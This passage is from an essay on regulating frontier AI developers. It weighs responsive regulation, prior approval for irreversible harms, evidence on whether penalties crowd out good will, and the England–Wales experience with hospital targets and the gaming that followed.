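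Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen and Christine Parker came closer to testing escalation in *Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement* (2009). They surveyed large Australian businesses about their dealings with the country's competition and consumer regulator. They separated a tit-for-tat version of the theory from one that stresses dialogue and repairing harm, and asked whether companies treated in either way showed better attitudes and behaviour afterwards. They found only limited evidence that they did. The survey also relied on companies' own accounts, and a company that resents its regulator may describe fair treatment as unfair.

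The broadest evidence comes from a 2016 systematic review of corporate crime deterrence by Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues, who pooled the results of dozens of earlier studies. They could reliably detect little effect from measures such as new laws or punishments when governments used them alone, but combinations of several measures reduced offending by both companies and individuals. Braithwaite cites the review as evidence that responsive regulation is effective. It supports mixing persuasion with punishment, but it provides little evidence on whether persuasion should come first, because its combined measures could include a regulator inspecting, teaching and fining companies all at once.

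The theory's popularity is not much evidence that it works, either. *Applications of Responsive Regulatory Theory in Australia and Overseas* (Ivec and Braithwaite, 2015) describes regulators that use it in areas from tax to gene technology. Ivec and Braithwaite did not evaluate whether it worked, and they found it hard to tell which agencies had changed their practices and which had only endorsed the idea.

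### Misread motives and other pressures

Critics doubt that regulators can judge motives well enough to choose the right rung. Defenders answer that tit-for-tat responds to what a company does, so the regulator doesn't need to know why. This works when it is clear whether a company has installed the monitors. But if engineers have tried to install them and failed, the regulator has to decide whether the company made a genuine effort, and it can get this wrong. Baldwin and Black note that Braithwaite himself later tied escalation to an assessment of the company's motives and abilities. He would negotiate with virtuous companies, deter rational ones and take licences away from irrational or incompetent ones. This makes better use of the pyramid, but it requires the regulator to judge motives, which gives up much of the advantage of tit-for-tat.

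Responding to a company's attitude can also be unfair. The legal scholar Karen Yeung objects that a company that causes widespread harm but cooperates may be treated leniently, while one that argues over a trivial breach faces severe penalties. A company with bad motives would do well under such a system if it were polite and had a large legal department.

Baldwin and Black's main complaint is that regulators are only one influence on a company, and competition or industry culture may matter far more. An AI developer that expects a rival to overtake it within weeks may regard a modest fine as a minor expense. Companies also deal with several regulators at once. In England, three bodies shared enforcement of the rules on cattle identification. If one official is trying to persuade a company while another prosecutes it, the company cannot tell whether cooperating will help it. OpenAI faced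 a similar situation when several state and federal bodies began investigating the Hugging Face incident.

Persuasion also needs some shared idea of what is wrong. Gezelius (2019), in *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, argues that tit-for-tat is most likely to succeed where the law matches the moral views of the people it governs. Most AI researchers would presumably agree that nobody should help a stranger make a biological weapon. They may see less wrong in failing to report a model's internal use, so an inspector who appeals to their consciences about that may not persuade them.

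In *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, Mascini (2013) criticizes how people have used responsive regulation more than the theory itself. He argues that practitioners and scholars reduced it largely to the pyramid, even though gradual escalation proved difficult in practice. Inspectors liked the pyramid partly because it justified their professional discretion. In focusing on the pyramid, scholars neglected the larger questions about regulating capitalism that had concerned Ayres and Braithwaite.

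Under tripartism, a public interest group sees everything the regulator sees, joins its negotiations with the company and can take the company to court itself. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted this because the conditions that help a regulator and a company cooperate also help the company win the regulator over. Grabosky and Braithwaite had found that regulators were less likely to prosecute when they oversaw few companies in a single industry, and when the same inspectors kept visiting the same companies. A frontier AI regulator would probably meet all these conditions. An outside group could object if officials kept choosing persuasion, but it would need access to test results that may be dangerous to spread.

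### When the first breach cannot be undone

Even a regulator with perfect judgement has to wait for evidence before it withdraws its trust. If it has a 30% chance of detecting each breach, an average of about 3.3 breaches (1 ÷ 0.3) will have occurred by the time it first detects one. There is a 34% chance that the first three all go unnoticed.

Trusting a developer until the regulator detects a breach is tolerable when the harms are small. If each breach is a late report that costs the public $1 million, the public loses about $3.3 million before the regulator responds, and the regulator can recover the money through a fine. But if each breach is a security lapse that gives a thief a 1% chance of copying a dangerous model's weights, the chance of a theft by the time the regulator first detects a lapse is about 3%. If a theft would cause $100 billion of harm, trusting the developer until then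 has an expected cost of more than $3 billion, and a fine can't retrieve the stolen weights.

Better detection reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A regulator that caught 90% of breaches would still face 1.1 on average by the time it caught the first, and one that caught every breach would still face one. If a company publishes the weights of a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, everyone will know that day, but people will already have made copies.

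A regulator can gain some time to act before harm occurs by requiring precautions and escalating when a company neglects them, since most lapses do no harm. In the example, it could require regular security drills and become stricter when a company skipped one, long before a thief had a chance to get in. This helps with dangers that build up through a series of visible lapses, but not when one decision is enough to cause the harm, as with publishing the weights.

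Baldwin and Black suggest that for potentially catastrophic risks the regulator may have to go straight to the upper levels of the pyramid. This could mean punishing the first breach severely, which might deter some knaves but would still come after the harm. It could also mean requiring developers to get the regulator's approval before doing anything irreversible. Only prior approval prevents the first breach by a company that wants to comply but has misjudged the danger.

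Approval is closer to Pettit's screening than to punishment. If every developer has to pass the same security check before it trains or uses a dangerous model, the government is not accusing any of them, just as airport staff do not accuse passengers by scanning them all. The check would have to come before internal use as well as release, since a thief can steal an unreleased model. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that governments could afford to punish automatically only for the most serious offences, because punishment is expensive. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a government could afford to check all of them for a short list of dangers.

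Starting higher up the pyramid therefore preserves part of the idea. The regulator could require prior approval where harm would be irreversible, and start with persuasion for failings that a company can put right, such as late reports and incomplete records. However, the regulator would then choose where to start based on the severity of the possible harm, and would consider the developer's good faith only afterwards. For the most severe harms, this is much the same as presuming the worst about the developer.

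A good record should not exempt a developer from these checks. A purely self-interested developer can easily file its reports on time for years and break the rules only when a breach is worth billions. The regulator would still have to review a reliable company's application, though it might reasonably do so faster.

Someone also has to decide in advance which harms belong on the list. Developers and regulators may both fail to recognise a new danger until a model has caused it, and until then it would start at the bottom of the pyramid with late reports. The regulator would also have fewer penalties left for a company that ignored the approval rule. A warning letter would do little to stop a developer already running a prohibited model, so the regulator would need the legal power and technical means to shut the model down the same day.

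## Does control destroy good will?

Prior approval and surprise inspections apply to conscientious developers as well as unscrupulous ones. People who favour trust think this wastes good developers' time and, worse, turns them into knaves by treating them as such. Economists call it *crowding out* when rewards, penalties or controls weaken a person's own wish to do right. People who favour suspicion usually assume that good people will keep behaving well whatever the rules are.

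The dispute would matter less if an overseer could manage without developers' good will. The economist Samuel Bowles (2014), in *Nicolò Machiavelli and the Origins of Mechanism Design*, explains that economists have devised schemes to make purely selfish people serve the public, but that these schemes need a designer who can see what people normally keep private and can impose unlimited penalties. An AI overseer can do neither, so it depends on engineers who look for dangers that no rule mentions.

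### Four ways to lose good will

Control can change how people think about an act. Tena-Sánchez imagines a reader in a public library who is briefly tempted to steal a book. Normally the reader would not consider his chances of getting away with it, and would feel guilty that the idea had crossed his mind. A large penalty or reward may lead him to start calculating. Similarly, an engineer who regards a safety test as part of doing the job properly might come to see it as a way to avoid a fine, and lose interest in any test the law does not require.

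Control can also insult people. If managers impose tough checks on staff who were already working reasonably well, the staff may resent the suspicion and start to behave as badly as the managers suspected. Tena-Sánchez adds that a worker who has to watch the clock all day for fear of a penalty will also notice when he could leave unseen.

A new penalty may lead people to think that others are cheating. Someone who complied because he thought everybody did may then feel foolish. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) cites experiments by Laetitia Mulder and colleagues in which introducing penalties could reduce cooperation among people who had trusted one another a great deal.

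Finally, well-motivated people may leave. Severe penalties can put conscientious people off a job, while very high rewards attract unscrupulous ones, so an organisation can get worse even if no individual's motives change. An engineer who could be prosecuted for an honest mistake might well prefer to work elsewhere. However, the people who have resigned from AI companies over safety have mostly complained of too little restraint.

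### Fining parents who came late

The most famous experiment on crowding out took place in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted how often parents at ten private day-care centres collected their children late. After four weeks, six centres picked at random announced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected ten or more minutes late. Late pickups at these centres averaged 8 a week before the fine and 16 a week during it. The centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, but late pickups stayed high, averaging nearly 19 a week over the last month of the study. At the four centres that never had a fine, late pickups drifted down from 10 to about 8 a week.

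The popular explanation is that the fine turned lateness from a discourtesy to the teachers into a service that parents could buy. At 10 shekels, the fine was usually no cheaper than paying a babysitter for the same time, since babysitters earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour and parents rarely came more than half an hour late. But it was small compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels.

Gneezy and Rustichini also offered an explanation in which nobody's conscience weakens. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents may have worried that a centre would eventually do something drastic, such as expel their child. The fine suggested that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. Lateness rose over three or four weeks, which is what one would expect if parents were cautiously checking for further consequences, and it stayed high afterwards because they had no new reason to worry. (A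 weakening social norm might also spread gradually, so the timing doesn't settle the matter.)

A completely selfish AI company could react the same way. If it had vaguely feared a ruinous response to skipping a safety test, a law with a small maximum fine might reassure it.

The result is less solid than its fame suggests, because the experiment was so small that each centre matters a good deal. An earlier draft by Gneezy and Rustichini (1998), also called *A Fine is a Price*, includes a seventh centre with a fine, where lateness barely changed. The published version leaves out two centres on the ground that their records were incomplete. With the seventh centre included, the average number of late pickups still almost doubles, from 7.8 to 14.9 a week.

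Later research has not produced the same result. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the day-care situation to people recruited online and asked how they would behave. In the initial results, people expected less lateness from themselves when there was a fine, and the fine did not change their moral view of lateness in the way the popular explanation requires.

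Deschamps and Pénin studied parents in Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris that began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in January 2013. Late pickups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had consulted parents beforehand and stressed the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Because the town did all this at once, we can't tell which part worked, and there were no unfined centres for comparison. Lateness had also been much rarer to begin with, at about five pickups a month for each centre. Still, parents in Asnières had no reason to think a small fixed payment was the worst penalty they faced.

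### Distrust in the laboratory

The Haifa notice went to every parent, so it is not a good test of whether distrust offends people. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested this with a game for two players, here called the boss and the worker. The worker has 120 points and decides how many to give up, and the boss receives two points for each point given up. Before the worker decides, the boss can leave the choice open or impose a minimum.

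| Minimum the boss could impose | Average given when trusted | Average given when controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25 | 12 |
| 10 points | 23 | 17.5 |
| 20 points | 17 | 25 |

The lowest minimum did the most damage, because it offended workers without forcing them to give much. The highest minimum also offended workers, but it made the selfish ones give enough to leave the boss better off. Deschamps and Pénin point to a similar pattern in "Pay enough or don't pay at all", another experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini, on children collecting for charity. If AI companies resemble these players, a token fine may be worse than a large one or none.

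In *Hidden costs of control* (2011), Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner repeated the versions with the two lower minimums four times, with 476 people. Many workers again gave less when the boss controlled them, but the loss was usually too small to seriously reduce the benefit of the minimum. In August 2026, FORRT's database of replications (*The Hidden Costs of Control*) still listed this as the only repetition and recorded its outcome as mixed.

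Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then paid another 228 people a flat fee, so their choices in the game no longer affected their earnings. This time the damage from control clearly outweighed the benefit. People apparently claim to resent control more than they show when their own money is at stake, which is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask AI staff how they would react to a strict law.

A regulator may also cause less offence than a boss who singles out one worker. In *Legitimacy of Control* (2011), Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic found that people reacted less badly to a minimum when it was not aimed only at them, or when it protected something that already belonged to the boss. A safety law that covers every frontier developer meets the first condition, and arguably the second, since it protects the public from harm.

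### Nuclear waste and blood

The evidence on rewards also depends on whether researchers asked people what they would do or observed what they did. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed residents around Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village and possible site for a nuclear waste store. About 51% said they would accept it. The interviewers then asked the same people whether they would accept it if parliament paid every resident a few thousand dollars a year, and support fell to 25%. Raising the offer won over only one of those who had refused.

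Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that payment had weakened the residents' sense of civic duty. The residents might instead have taken the offer as a sign that the store was dangerous, though few said so when asked. The interview offer was also hypothetical, so nobody was going to be paid for accepting it. A 2022 paper by Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues reports a randomised choice experiment with a different result. People became less willing to support nuclear power if it meant a waste store nearby, but economic incentives reduced this reluctance.

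Researchers have studied blood donation for longer, and with real donors. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), the British social researcher Richard Titmuss compared Britain, where donors were unpaid, with the United States, where many sold their blood. He argued that payment discouraged altruism and reduced both the supply and the quality of blood. But the two countries differed in many other ways. According to Deschamps and Pénin, early studies found that moderate payments reduced the amount of blood students offered and larger payments increased it again.

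Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson ran a better test in Sweden, published in 2008. They invited students to take the health examination needed to become a blood donor, and offered some of them 50 kronor, about $7. Among women, the offer cut the share who agreed from 52% to 30%. When women could give the money to charity, 53% agreed. Payment had no significant effect on men.

Larger field trials later found mostly the opposite. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim worked with the American Red Cross, which offered some past donors gift cards worth $5, $10 or $15. Donors who were offered a card gave more often, and larger cards had a greater effect. Some of the increase came from donors who would otherwise have gone to another blood drive. Unlike in Haifa, the researchers found no long-term effect after the offers ended. In a 2013 review of field evidence, the three economists reported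 that 18 of 19 kinds of reward had increased donations.

However, because a gift card expresses thanks and a fine does not, the blood trials are good evidence that money doesn't always spoil a generous act, but weaker evidence about penalties. On penalties, the Haifa result is striking but small, the French one points the other way, and the laboratory results suggest that control does reduce good will, though the loss is often smaller than the gain from control.

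### How much demoralisation is too much?

Control may still be worthwhile even if it weakens good will. Goodin (2000) considers this question for contracts in *Trusting individuals versus trusting institutions*. He accepts that institutions designed for knaves will certainly increase compliance if good people stay good regardless. He then uses a deliberately simple model to work out how badly enforcement would have to demoralise people before society would do better to trust them to keep their word.

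The reasoning is easy to follow with invented numbers. Suppose that 80% of developers comply unprompted and the other 20% are knaves, who break the rules whenever nobody stops them. Without enforcement, compliance is 80%. Now suppose that enforcement turns a quarter of the willing developers into knaves. A quarter of 80 is 20, so 60% are still willing and 40% are knaves. If enforcement makes a share *e* of all the knaves comply, total compliance is:

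60% + 40% × *e*

Compliance under enforcement is higher than 80% only if *e* is more than one half. An overseer that controls 30% of the knaves gets 72% compliance, which is less than if it had done nothing, while one that controls 90% gets 96%. With only five developers, four comply at first and enforcement turns one of them into a knave. The overseer must then control both knaves to get more compliance than it had at the start.

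More generally, let *g* be the share who comply unprompted and *c* the share of these whom enforcement turns into knaves. Enforcement raises compliance if:

*e* > *gc* ÷ (1 − *g* + *gc*)

| Comply unprompted | Share of these who become knaves | Share of all knaves the overseer must control to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 20% |
| 80% | 5% | 17% |
| 80% | 25% | 50% |
| 95% | 25% | 83% |

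Enforcement is riskiest in an industry that was already behaving well, because there is more good will to lose and there are fewer bad actors to catch. So people may disagree about strict rules for AI because they disagree about how many developers are conscientious now, even if they agree about how much enforcement crowds out good will.

The answer can also differ between duties. An inspector can easily check whether monitors are running, and might make 90% of knaves comply with a rule that requires them. But it is hard to tell whether staff are searching seriously for unexpected dangers, so the inspector might get only 10% of knaves to do that. If enforcement turns a quarter of the willing developers into knaves, compliance on monitors rises from 80% to 96%, while serious searching falls from 80% to 64%. Official figures would show the improvement but probably not the decline.

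This arithmetic counts every breach equally, which is wrong where one breach could cause a catastrophe. An overseer might reasonably accept many half-hearted tests to prevent a single theft of a dangerous model's weights. The arithmetic also leaves out careless developers, who may break a rule without having lost any good will.

### Can strict rules make people better?

Some philosophers argue that strictness can encourage virtue. Kogelmann (2023), in *In defense of knavish constitutions*, argues that politics turns people into knaves under any constitution, so critics are wrong to blame the strict ones. He also argues that a constitution with constraints designed for knaves cultivates virtue better than one without them, so anyone who wants virtuous politicians should design institutions as if politicians were knaves.

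His first point applies well to AI. Competition tempts developers to cut corners under any system of oversight, and a company that starts out conscientious may not stay that way if the government leaves it alone. Deschamps and Pénin describe how this happens with parents, most of whom come on time partly because they believe that others do. If they see people arriving late without consequences, they may stop making the effort. A penalty can then protect good will by showing that cheats do not get away with it. But a penalty can also damage good will by revealing cheating that nobody had suspected. Which effect occurs may depend on what people already know. Frontier developers watch their rivals closely, so a fine for a notorious breach would reveal little they did not already know.

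The claim that constraints cultivate virtue needs more evidence. They may do so through habit. If the law forces a company to record every alarm, its staff may eventually find it odd not to. In that case, we would expect the company to keep recording alarms after the rule ends. If the rule instead crowds out good will, we would expect the company to record fewer alarms after the rule ends than it did before the rule began.

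In *Motivation Crowding Theory*, Frey and Jegen (2000) surveyed the early research and found evidence that outside intervention can weaken good motives in some conditions and strengthen them in others. Bowles illustrates the favourable conditions with a decree that the Athenian assembly passed in 325 BCE. Athens was sending 289 ships to found a colony and naval base in the Adriatic, and wealthy citizens had to fit them out quickly. The first three to bring a ship to the docks would receive crowns worth 500, 300 and 200 drachmas, and a herald would announce the awards at a festival. Anyone who failed in his duty would be fined 10,000 drachmas, which would go to honour the goddess Athena. The assembly also explained in the decree that the base would secure the city's grain trade and guard against pirates. A citizen who thought his burden unfair could challenge a richer man to take it over.

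These incentives were large, but they came with a public reason and public honour. The officials did not profit from the fines, and people had a way to object. Bowles rewrites the Haifa notice along the same lines. His version thanks parents for being punctual, explains that lateness upsets children and keeps staff from their families, and gives an award to parents who are never late. It also sets a fine of 1,000 shekels, a hundred times the real one, and lets parents appeal to a group of parents and staff. He notes that the researchers deliberately kept the original notice bland, because a moral message would have made it hard to measure the effect of the fine alone.

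Nobody has tried Bowles's notice, but lateness fell under the French scheme, which had several of the same features. An AI law could easily copy much of the notice without reducing the penalty. The regulator could explain which danger each duty is meant to prevent, publicly credit developers that report their own failures, and spend the fines on safety research instead of adding them to its own budget. This also fits Pettit's advice to avoid sanctions that insult people who would have complied anyway.

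### Boards, engineers and an experiment worth running

The subjects of these studies were parents, villagers, students and blood donors. Unlike them, a company's board answers to investors. It probably treats most fines as a cost already, so it may have little good will for a fine to destroy. But if the maximum penalty is low, the board can still learn that it has nothing worse to fear.

Companies can also resist in an organised way, which a parent in Haifa could not. According to Tena-Sánchez, Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan warned in 1982 that regulation based mainly on penalties can produce a culture of resistance. In such a culture, companies tell one another about loopholes and lobby to repeal the rules, and the government responds with more detailed rules. A company might do all this out of self-interest, so resistance alone does not prove that the rules destroyed its good will.

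Engineers are more like the people in the experiments. Much of the work that no inspector can check depends on their curiosity and conscience, and they may dislike being treated as suspects. But most of them would never meet the regulator and would experience a strict law only through their managers, who might turn it into a sensible routine or into hours of pointless forms. Some engineers would welcome a strict law, such as a tester who has been losing arguments with the launch team and whose case would be stronger if the law required the test she wanted.

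Makkai and Braithwaite's finding about respectful inspectors is probably the closest comparison, but a nursing home is a long way from an AI laboratory.

There are too few frontier developers for an experiment that compares whole companies, but one could compare their many teams. Several developers could let an independent evaluator randomly divide a hundred testing teams into two equal groups. One group would face surprise inspections and penalties for missing required tests, while the other would report on itself. The evaluator would secretly plant flaws in the systems the teams were testing, including some that no required test would reveal, and count how many each group found and reported. It would also record who left. To test the effect of insult, it could tell some of the inspected teams that inspections applied to everyone and others that they were being inspected because of their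 own record.

After six months the inspections would stop, but the evaluator would keep planting flaws. If crowding out is serious, the inspected teams should run more of the required tests than the uninspected teams but find fewer of the other flaws, even after inspections end. If strict rules build good habits, the inspected teams should find at least as many of those flaws throughout. The experiment would have weaknesses, since teams would talk to one another, the companies that agreed to take part might be more conscientious than those that refused, and any effect on boards would go unmeasured. But it would measure the voluntary effort that the two sides disagree about, which attitude surveys and counts of completed forms cannot do.

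## Does performance improve when trust is withdrawn? Evidence from England and Wales

Nobody has yet tested whether withdrawing trust from AI companies improves their performance, but British politics produced a rough natural experiment in hospitals, ambulance services and schools. England and Wales ran these services under the same rules until 1999, when Wales gained its own assembly with control over health and education. The two countries soon chose opposite ways of overseeing the people who worked in them.

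From 2000 the English government published ratings of its hospitals and dismissed managers whose hospitals failed. Wales went on trusting its services to do their best, and in 2001 it stopped publishing the tables that ranked its schools. Bevan and Scott (2019), in *A new economics of public services*, call the Welsh approach "trust and altruism". It treats everyone as what Le Grand calls a knight, someone motivated by altruism, so if a hospital does badly, the obvious explanation is that it needs more money. A knave, who is motivated by self-interest, soon learns that failing brings in more money. Wales's auditor reported in 2005 that people in the health service thought the government rewarded hospitals for missing their waiting-time targets.

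### Stars, targets and dismissals

Every year from 2001 to 2005, the English government gave each hospital between zero and three stars. Besley, Bevan and Burchardi (2009) explain in *Naming and shaming* that nine key targets counted most, six of them on waiting times. The other three concerned balanced budgets, clean wards and the working lives of staff. About forty lesser measures, including death rates and patient surveys, also affected the result.

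The best-known target limited how long patients could wait for a planned admission after a specialist had put them on the list. The government cut the limit from 18 months in March 2001 to six months in December 2005, in steps of three months. Hospitals with three stars gained more freedom from central control. In the first year twelve hospitals received no stars. The health secretary called them the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs.

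The shame reached ordinary staff as well. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes a hospital with no stars where nurses asked for changing rooms because people accosted them in the street when they wore their uniforms. In 2004 the *Sun*, which sold over three million copies, gave two pages to the bosses of that year's nine worst hospitals under the headline "You make us sick!"

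Wales had targets too, but hospitals could miss them with little consequence. In 2003–04 Welsh hospitals had 104 targets, and managers were unsure which mattered most. The government let some hospitals exceed the waiting limits without telling the public, and it published no ranking of hospitals.

An American experiment suggests why the ranking mattered. The health researcher Judith Hibbard and her colleagues studied a report that compared the quality of care at 24 hospitals in Wisconsin. They publicised one group's results, sent a second group its results privately, and gave a third group nothing. The first group made significantly greater efforts to improve than the other two. Its hospitals had not lost patients to better ones, and their managers had not expected them to, but managers at those with poor results worried about reputation. Star ratings did the four things Hibbard concluded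 a report on performance needs to do: rank organisations, reach a wide public, be easy to understand and appear regularly.

### Shorter waits, faster ambulances and lower grades

By March 2003 hardly anyone in England had been waiting more than a year for a planned admission, while 16% of people on the list in Wales had. Besley and colleagues compared changes at individual hospitals in the two countries and estimated that the first three English targets eliminated waits above the limit at a typical hospital. The nine-month target cut the number of people waiting between nine and twelve months by 67%.

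Scotland did not adopt star ratings either, and *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compares it with England. The study found that the English regime shortened the average wait by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait by 55 days. The regime also raised planned admissions by 11%, so hospitals did not cut their waits by treating fewer people.

To clear the longest waits, English hospitals at first made newer patients wait longer. Besley and colleagues calculated that without this, the average wait in the first two years would have been up to a month shorter. The effect had disappeared by the fourth year.

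England and Wales both set ambulance crews a target of reaching 75% of "category A" calls, which may be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. England included the target in its star ratings from 2002. In Bevan and Hamblin's figures, the results closely followed the ratings.

| Standard for English ambulance services | Place in the star ratings | Services meeting it in 2000–01 (of 32) | Services meeting it in 2004–05 (of 31) |
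|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 26 |
| 95% of category A calls within 14 minutes (towns) or 19 (countryside) | Key target | 19 | 25 |
| 95% of less urgent calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Lesser target, dropped in 2004 | 13 | 7 |
| 75% of less urgent calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 |

The Welsh ambulance service never reached the 75% target. The Welsh government lowered it to 65% in 2004 and to 60% a year later, but the service missed those targets too.

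In schools, Wales made the change when it stopped publishing tables of each school's exam results in July 2001. Both countries had published these tables since 1992, and newspapers ranked schools by the share of pupils who gained at least five good passes in the GCSE exams at age 16. Burgess, Wilson and Worth (2010), in *A natural experiment in school accountability*, matched Welsh schools with similar English ones and allowed for pupils' earlier test results, family poverty and school spending. After the change, Welsh pupils did worse by an average of 1.92 GCSE grades each, or roughly one grade in each of two subjects. The share with five good passes fell by 3.4 percentage points relative to England.

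Schools in the top quarter of the tables showed no effect. The losses were largest at the schools a ranking would have embarrassed, those with the poorest pupils and the weakest earlier results.

### What else differed between the countries

Health spending per person rose at a similar rate in both countries, so differences in funding are unlikely to explain the hospital results. The Welsh ambulance service spent more per person than services in rural England. Extra money may still have been necessary, since the comparison covers a period when budgets were growing quickly. A government that published ratings while cutting budgets might have seen much less improvement.

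The two countries also counted patients differently. Welsh lists included everyone referred to a hospital, while English lists included only people referred by family doctors and dentists. This difference matters less because the researchers compared changes over time as well as levels. A second paper by Propper's group, *Did targets and terror reduce waiting times in England* (2008), found that the results of comparisons with Scotland depended on whether they used published or unpublished figures.

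A bigger problem is that England ranked hospitals, threatened managers' jobs, rewarded success and sent in inspectors all at once. Bevan and Hamblin acknowledge that nobody has separated the effect of public shame from that of possible dismissal. The school study does better at isolating the effect of one change, because Wales kept its inspections, examinations and most other rules when it dropped the league tables. England also had a reading programme in its primary schools and changed vocational qualifications two years before Wales did, but Burgess and colleagues thought neither difference could explain much of the gap.

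Gwyn Bevan, who co-wrote four of these papers, was not a neutral observer, because he had been a director of the English health inspectorate and had helped it to develop the star ratings. However, the groups led by Propper and Burgess, which did not include him, reached similar conclusions. Scotland's later history also supports his conclusions. LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, which summarises his research, reports that Scotland's performance caught up with England's after Scotland also began to hold services to their targets.

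Even if withdrawing trust caused the improvement, the people who had been trusted weren't necessarily knaves. Auditors blamed the Welsh ambulance service's failures on rigid shift patterns, old vehicles, a poor radio network and managers who never compared their service with others. These are the failings of a careless organisation. In Essex, new managers improved response times by buying vehicles, raising morale and changing how they deployed crews. The threat of a bad rating may have worked partly by forcing somebody to find out why the ambulances were late.

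### Three kinds of gaming

Bevan and Hood found that many English managers had also met their targets in ways the government never intended. They compared the English regime, which they called "targets and terror", with the Soviet system of production targets, and looked for three kinds of gaming that economists had found in Soviet factories.

The first is the ratchet effect. If planners base next year's target on this year's output, a manager who does very well gets a harder target. A sensible Soviet director therefore beat his target by 5% but never by 25%. Earlier researchers had found the same caution under the NHS's cost targets in the 1990s.

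Threshold effects occur when a target gives people no reason to do better than it requires. Ambulance services clustered just above the 75% target. Critics alleged that some met it by moving depots from the countryside into towns, where crews could reach more people within eight minutes. People on remote farms could then wait longer even though the service met its target.

The third kind, output distortion, did the most harm. It means meeting a target at the expense of something the target leaves out. Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours of arrival, so some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of meeting the limit, and those ambulances could not answer other calls. Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring their performance. Hospitals also had to find a bed within twelve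 hours for anyone they admitted as an emergency, and some did so by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

Some staff changed the figures. National auditors found that nine NHS organisations had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients' records. Some of the adjustments were made by junior staff following a mistaken procedure, while others looked like deliberate manipulation. Spot checks at 41 hospitals found deliberate misreporting at three. About a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times from just over eight minutes to just under. Depending on the study, 7% to 33% of organisations had gamed their targets.

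### How much of the improvement was real?

Inspectors discovered the altered ambulance times by counting how many calls each service had recorded at each response time. The numbers fell fairly smoothly after the peak in services that had not altered their times, but in others they jumped at eight minutes and dropped sharply just after. The inspectors estimated that even the most extreme alterations had added no more than 6 percentage points to a service's score. Scores had risen by up to 20 points, so most of that rise was probably genuine.

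But the inspectors could not correct for differences in what counted as an emergency. Some services put fewer than 10% of their calls in category A and others more than 50%, and a service could improve its score by carefully choosing which calls to put there. Altering the records was also hard to stop. Auditors found that staff in Wiltshire had changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006, up to three years after inspectors identified the service as one of the worst offenders.

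Propper and colleagues found that hospital managers had taken some patients off the waiting lists, temporarily or permanently, to make the figures look better. They found no sign that hospitals were treating less urgent patients first or that death rates had risen. In schools, Burgess and colleagues compared the published measure with pupils' average points across all their exams, which newspapers did not use to rank schools. If English schools had been coaching pupils just to reach five good passes, the published measure should have moved much more than the average, but the two moved by about the same amount.

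The figures for emergency departments are harder to believe. In 2004–05 hospitals reported dealing with 96% of patients within four hours, but in a survey only 77% of patients said they had left within that time.

Gaming therefore did harm, but probably did not account for most of the improvement in waiting times, ambulance responses or exam results. Bevan and Hamblin add that if nobody tries to game a measure, it may be because nobody takes it seriously. Bevan and Scott think inspectors limited the gaming in England by visiting hospitals, ambulance services and schools.

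### When a target can be trusted

Bevan and Hood set out three conditions under which an overseer can rely on targets:

1. Most of the organisations are saints or honest triers, who do not game.
2. The targets do not turn many of these organisations into gamers.
3. The things the overseer can measure well make up so much of what matters that gaming can do little damage.

Targets are safe if the first two conditions both hold, or if the third does. Bevan and Hood thought the first was unproven for the English NHS, because nobody had looked for gaming systematically, and they doubted the second. An honest manager risks losing her job if she reports a missed target, while a neighbour who adjusts his figures keeps his, so she may start adjusting hers too. Unlike in the crowding-out experiments, she can lose her good will without resenting the target. The third condition plainly failed for the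 eye patients.

An overseer who doesn't know whether the conditions hold will struggle to interpret even a good result. London's ambulance service raised its category A score from 40% to 75.1%, a tenth of a point above the target. Auditors credited sound planning and management, but an official who saw only the score could not have ruled out that a few response times had been altered. The hospital that neglected its eye patients and the hospitals that turned trolleys into beds had also met their targets.

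The ratings were no better as a guide to overall quality. One study found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care. Bevan and Hood point out that the organisations concerned would not have lost a star for either the deaths of children at Bristol or Harold Shipman's murders.

Bevan and Hood recommended systematic checks of the figures, which the government had never carried out. Ministers benefited from good results too, so they had little reason to look hard. Bevan and Hood also wanted some uncertainty about what inspectors would measure and when, just as drivers may know where the speed cameras are but not which ones are working. Finally, they wanted more visits, because staff who are unhappy about what is happening will often tip off an inspector. The government was moving towards fewer visits at the time.

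### The hospital that was "most improved"

The Commission for Health Improvement, the inspectorate where Bevan had worked, used to send teams to hospitals for a week at a time. Jarman (2013) notes that the commission found problems in 2002 at Mid Staffordshire, the NHS organisation that ran Stafford's hospital. The hospital still received three stars the following year, but lost them in 2004.

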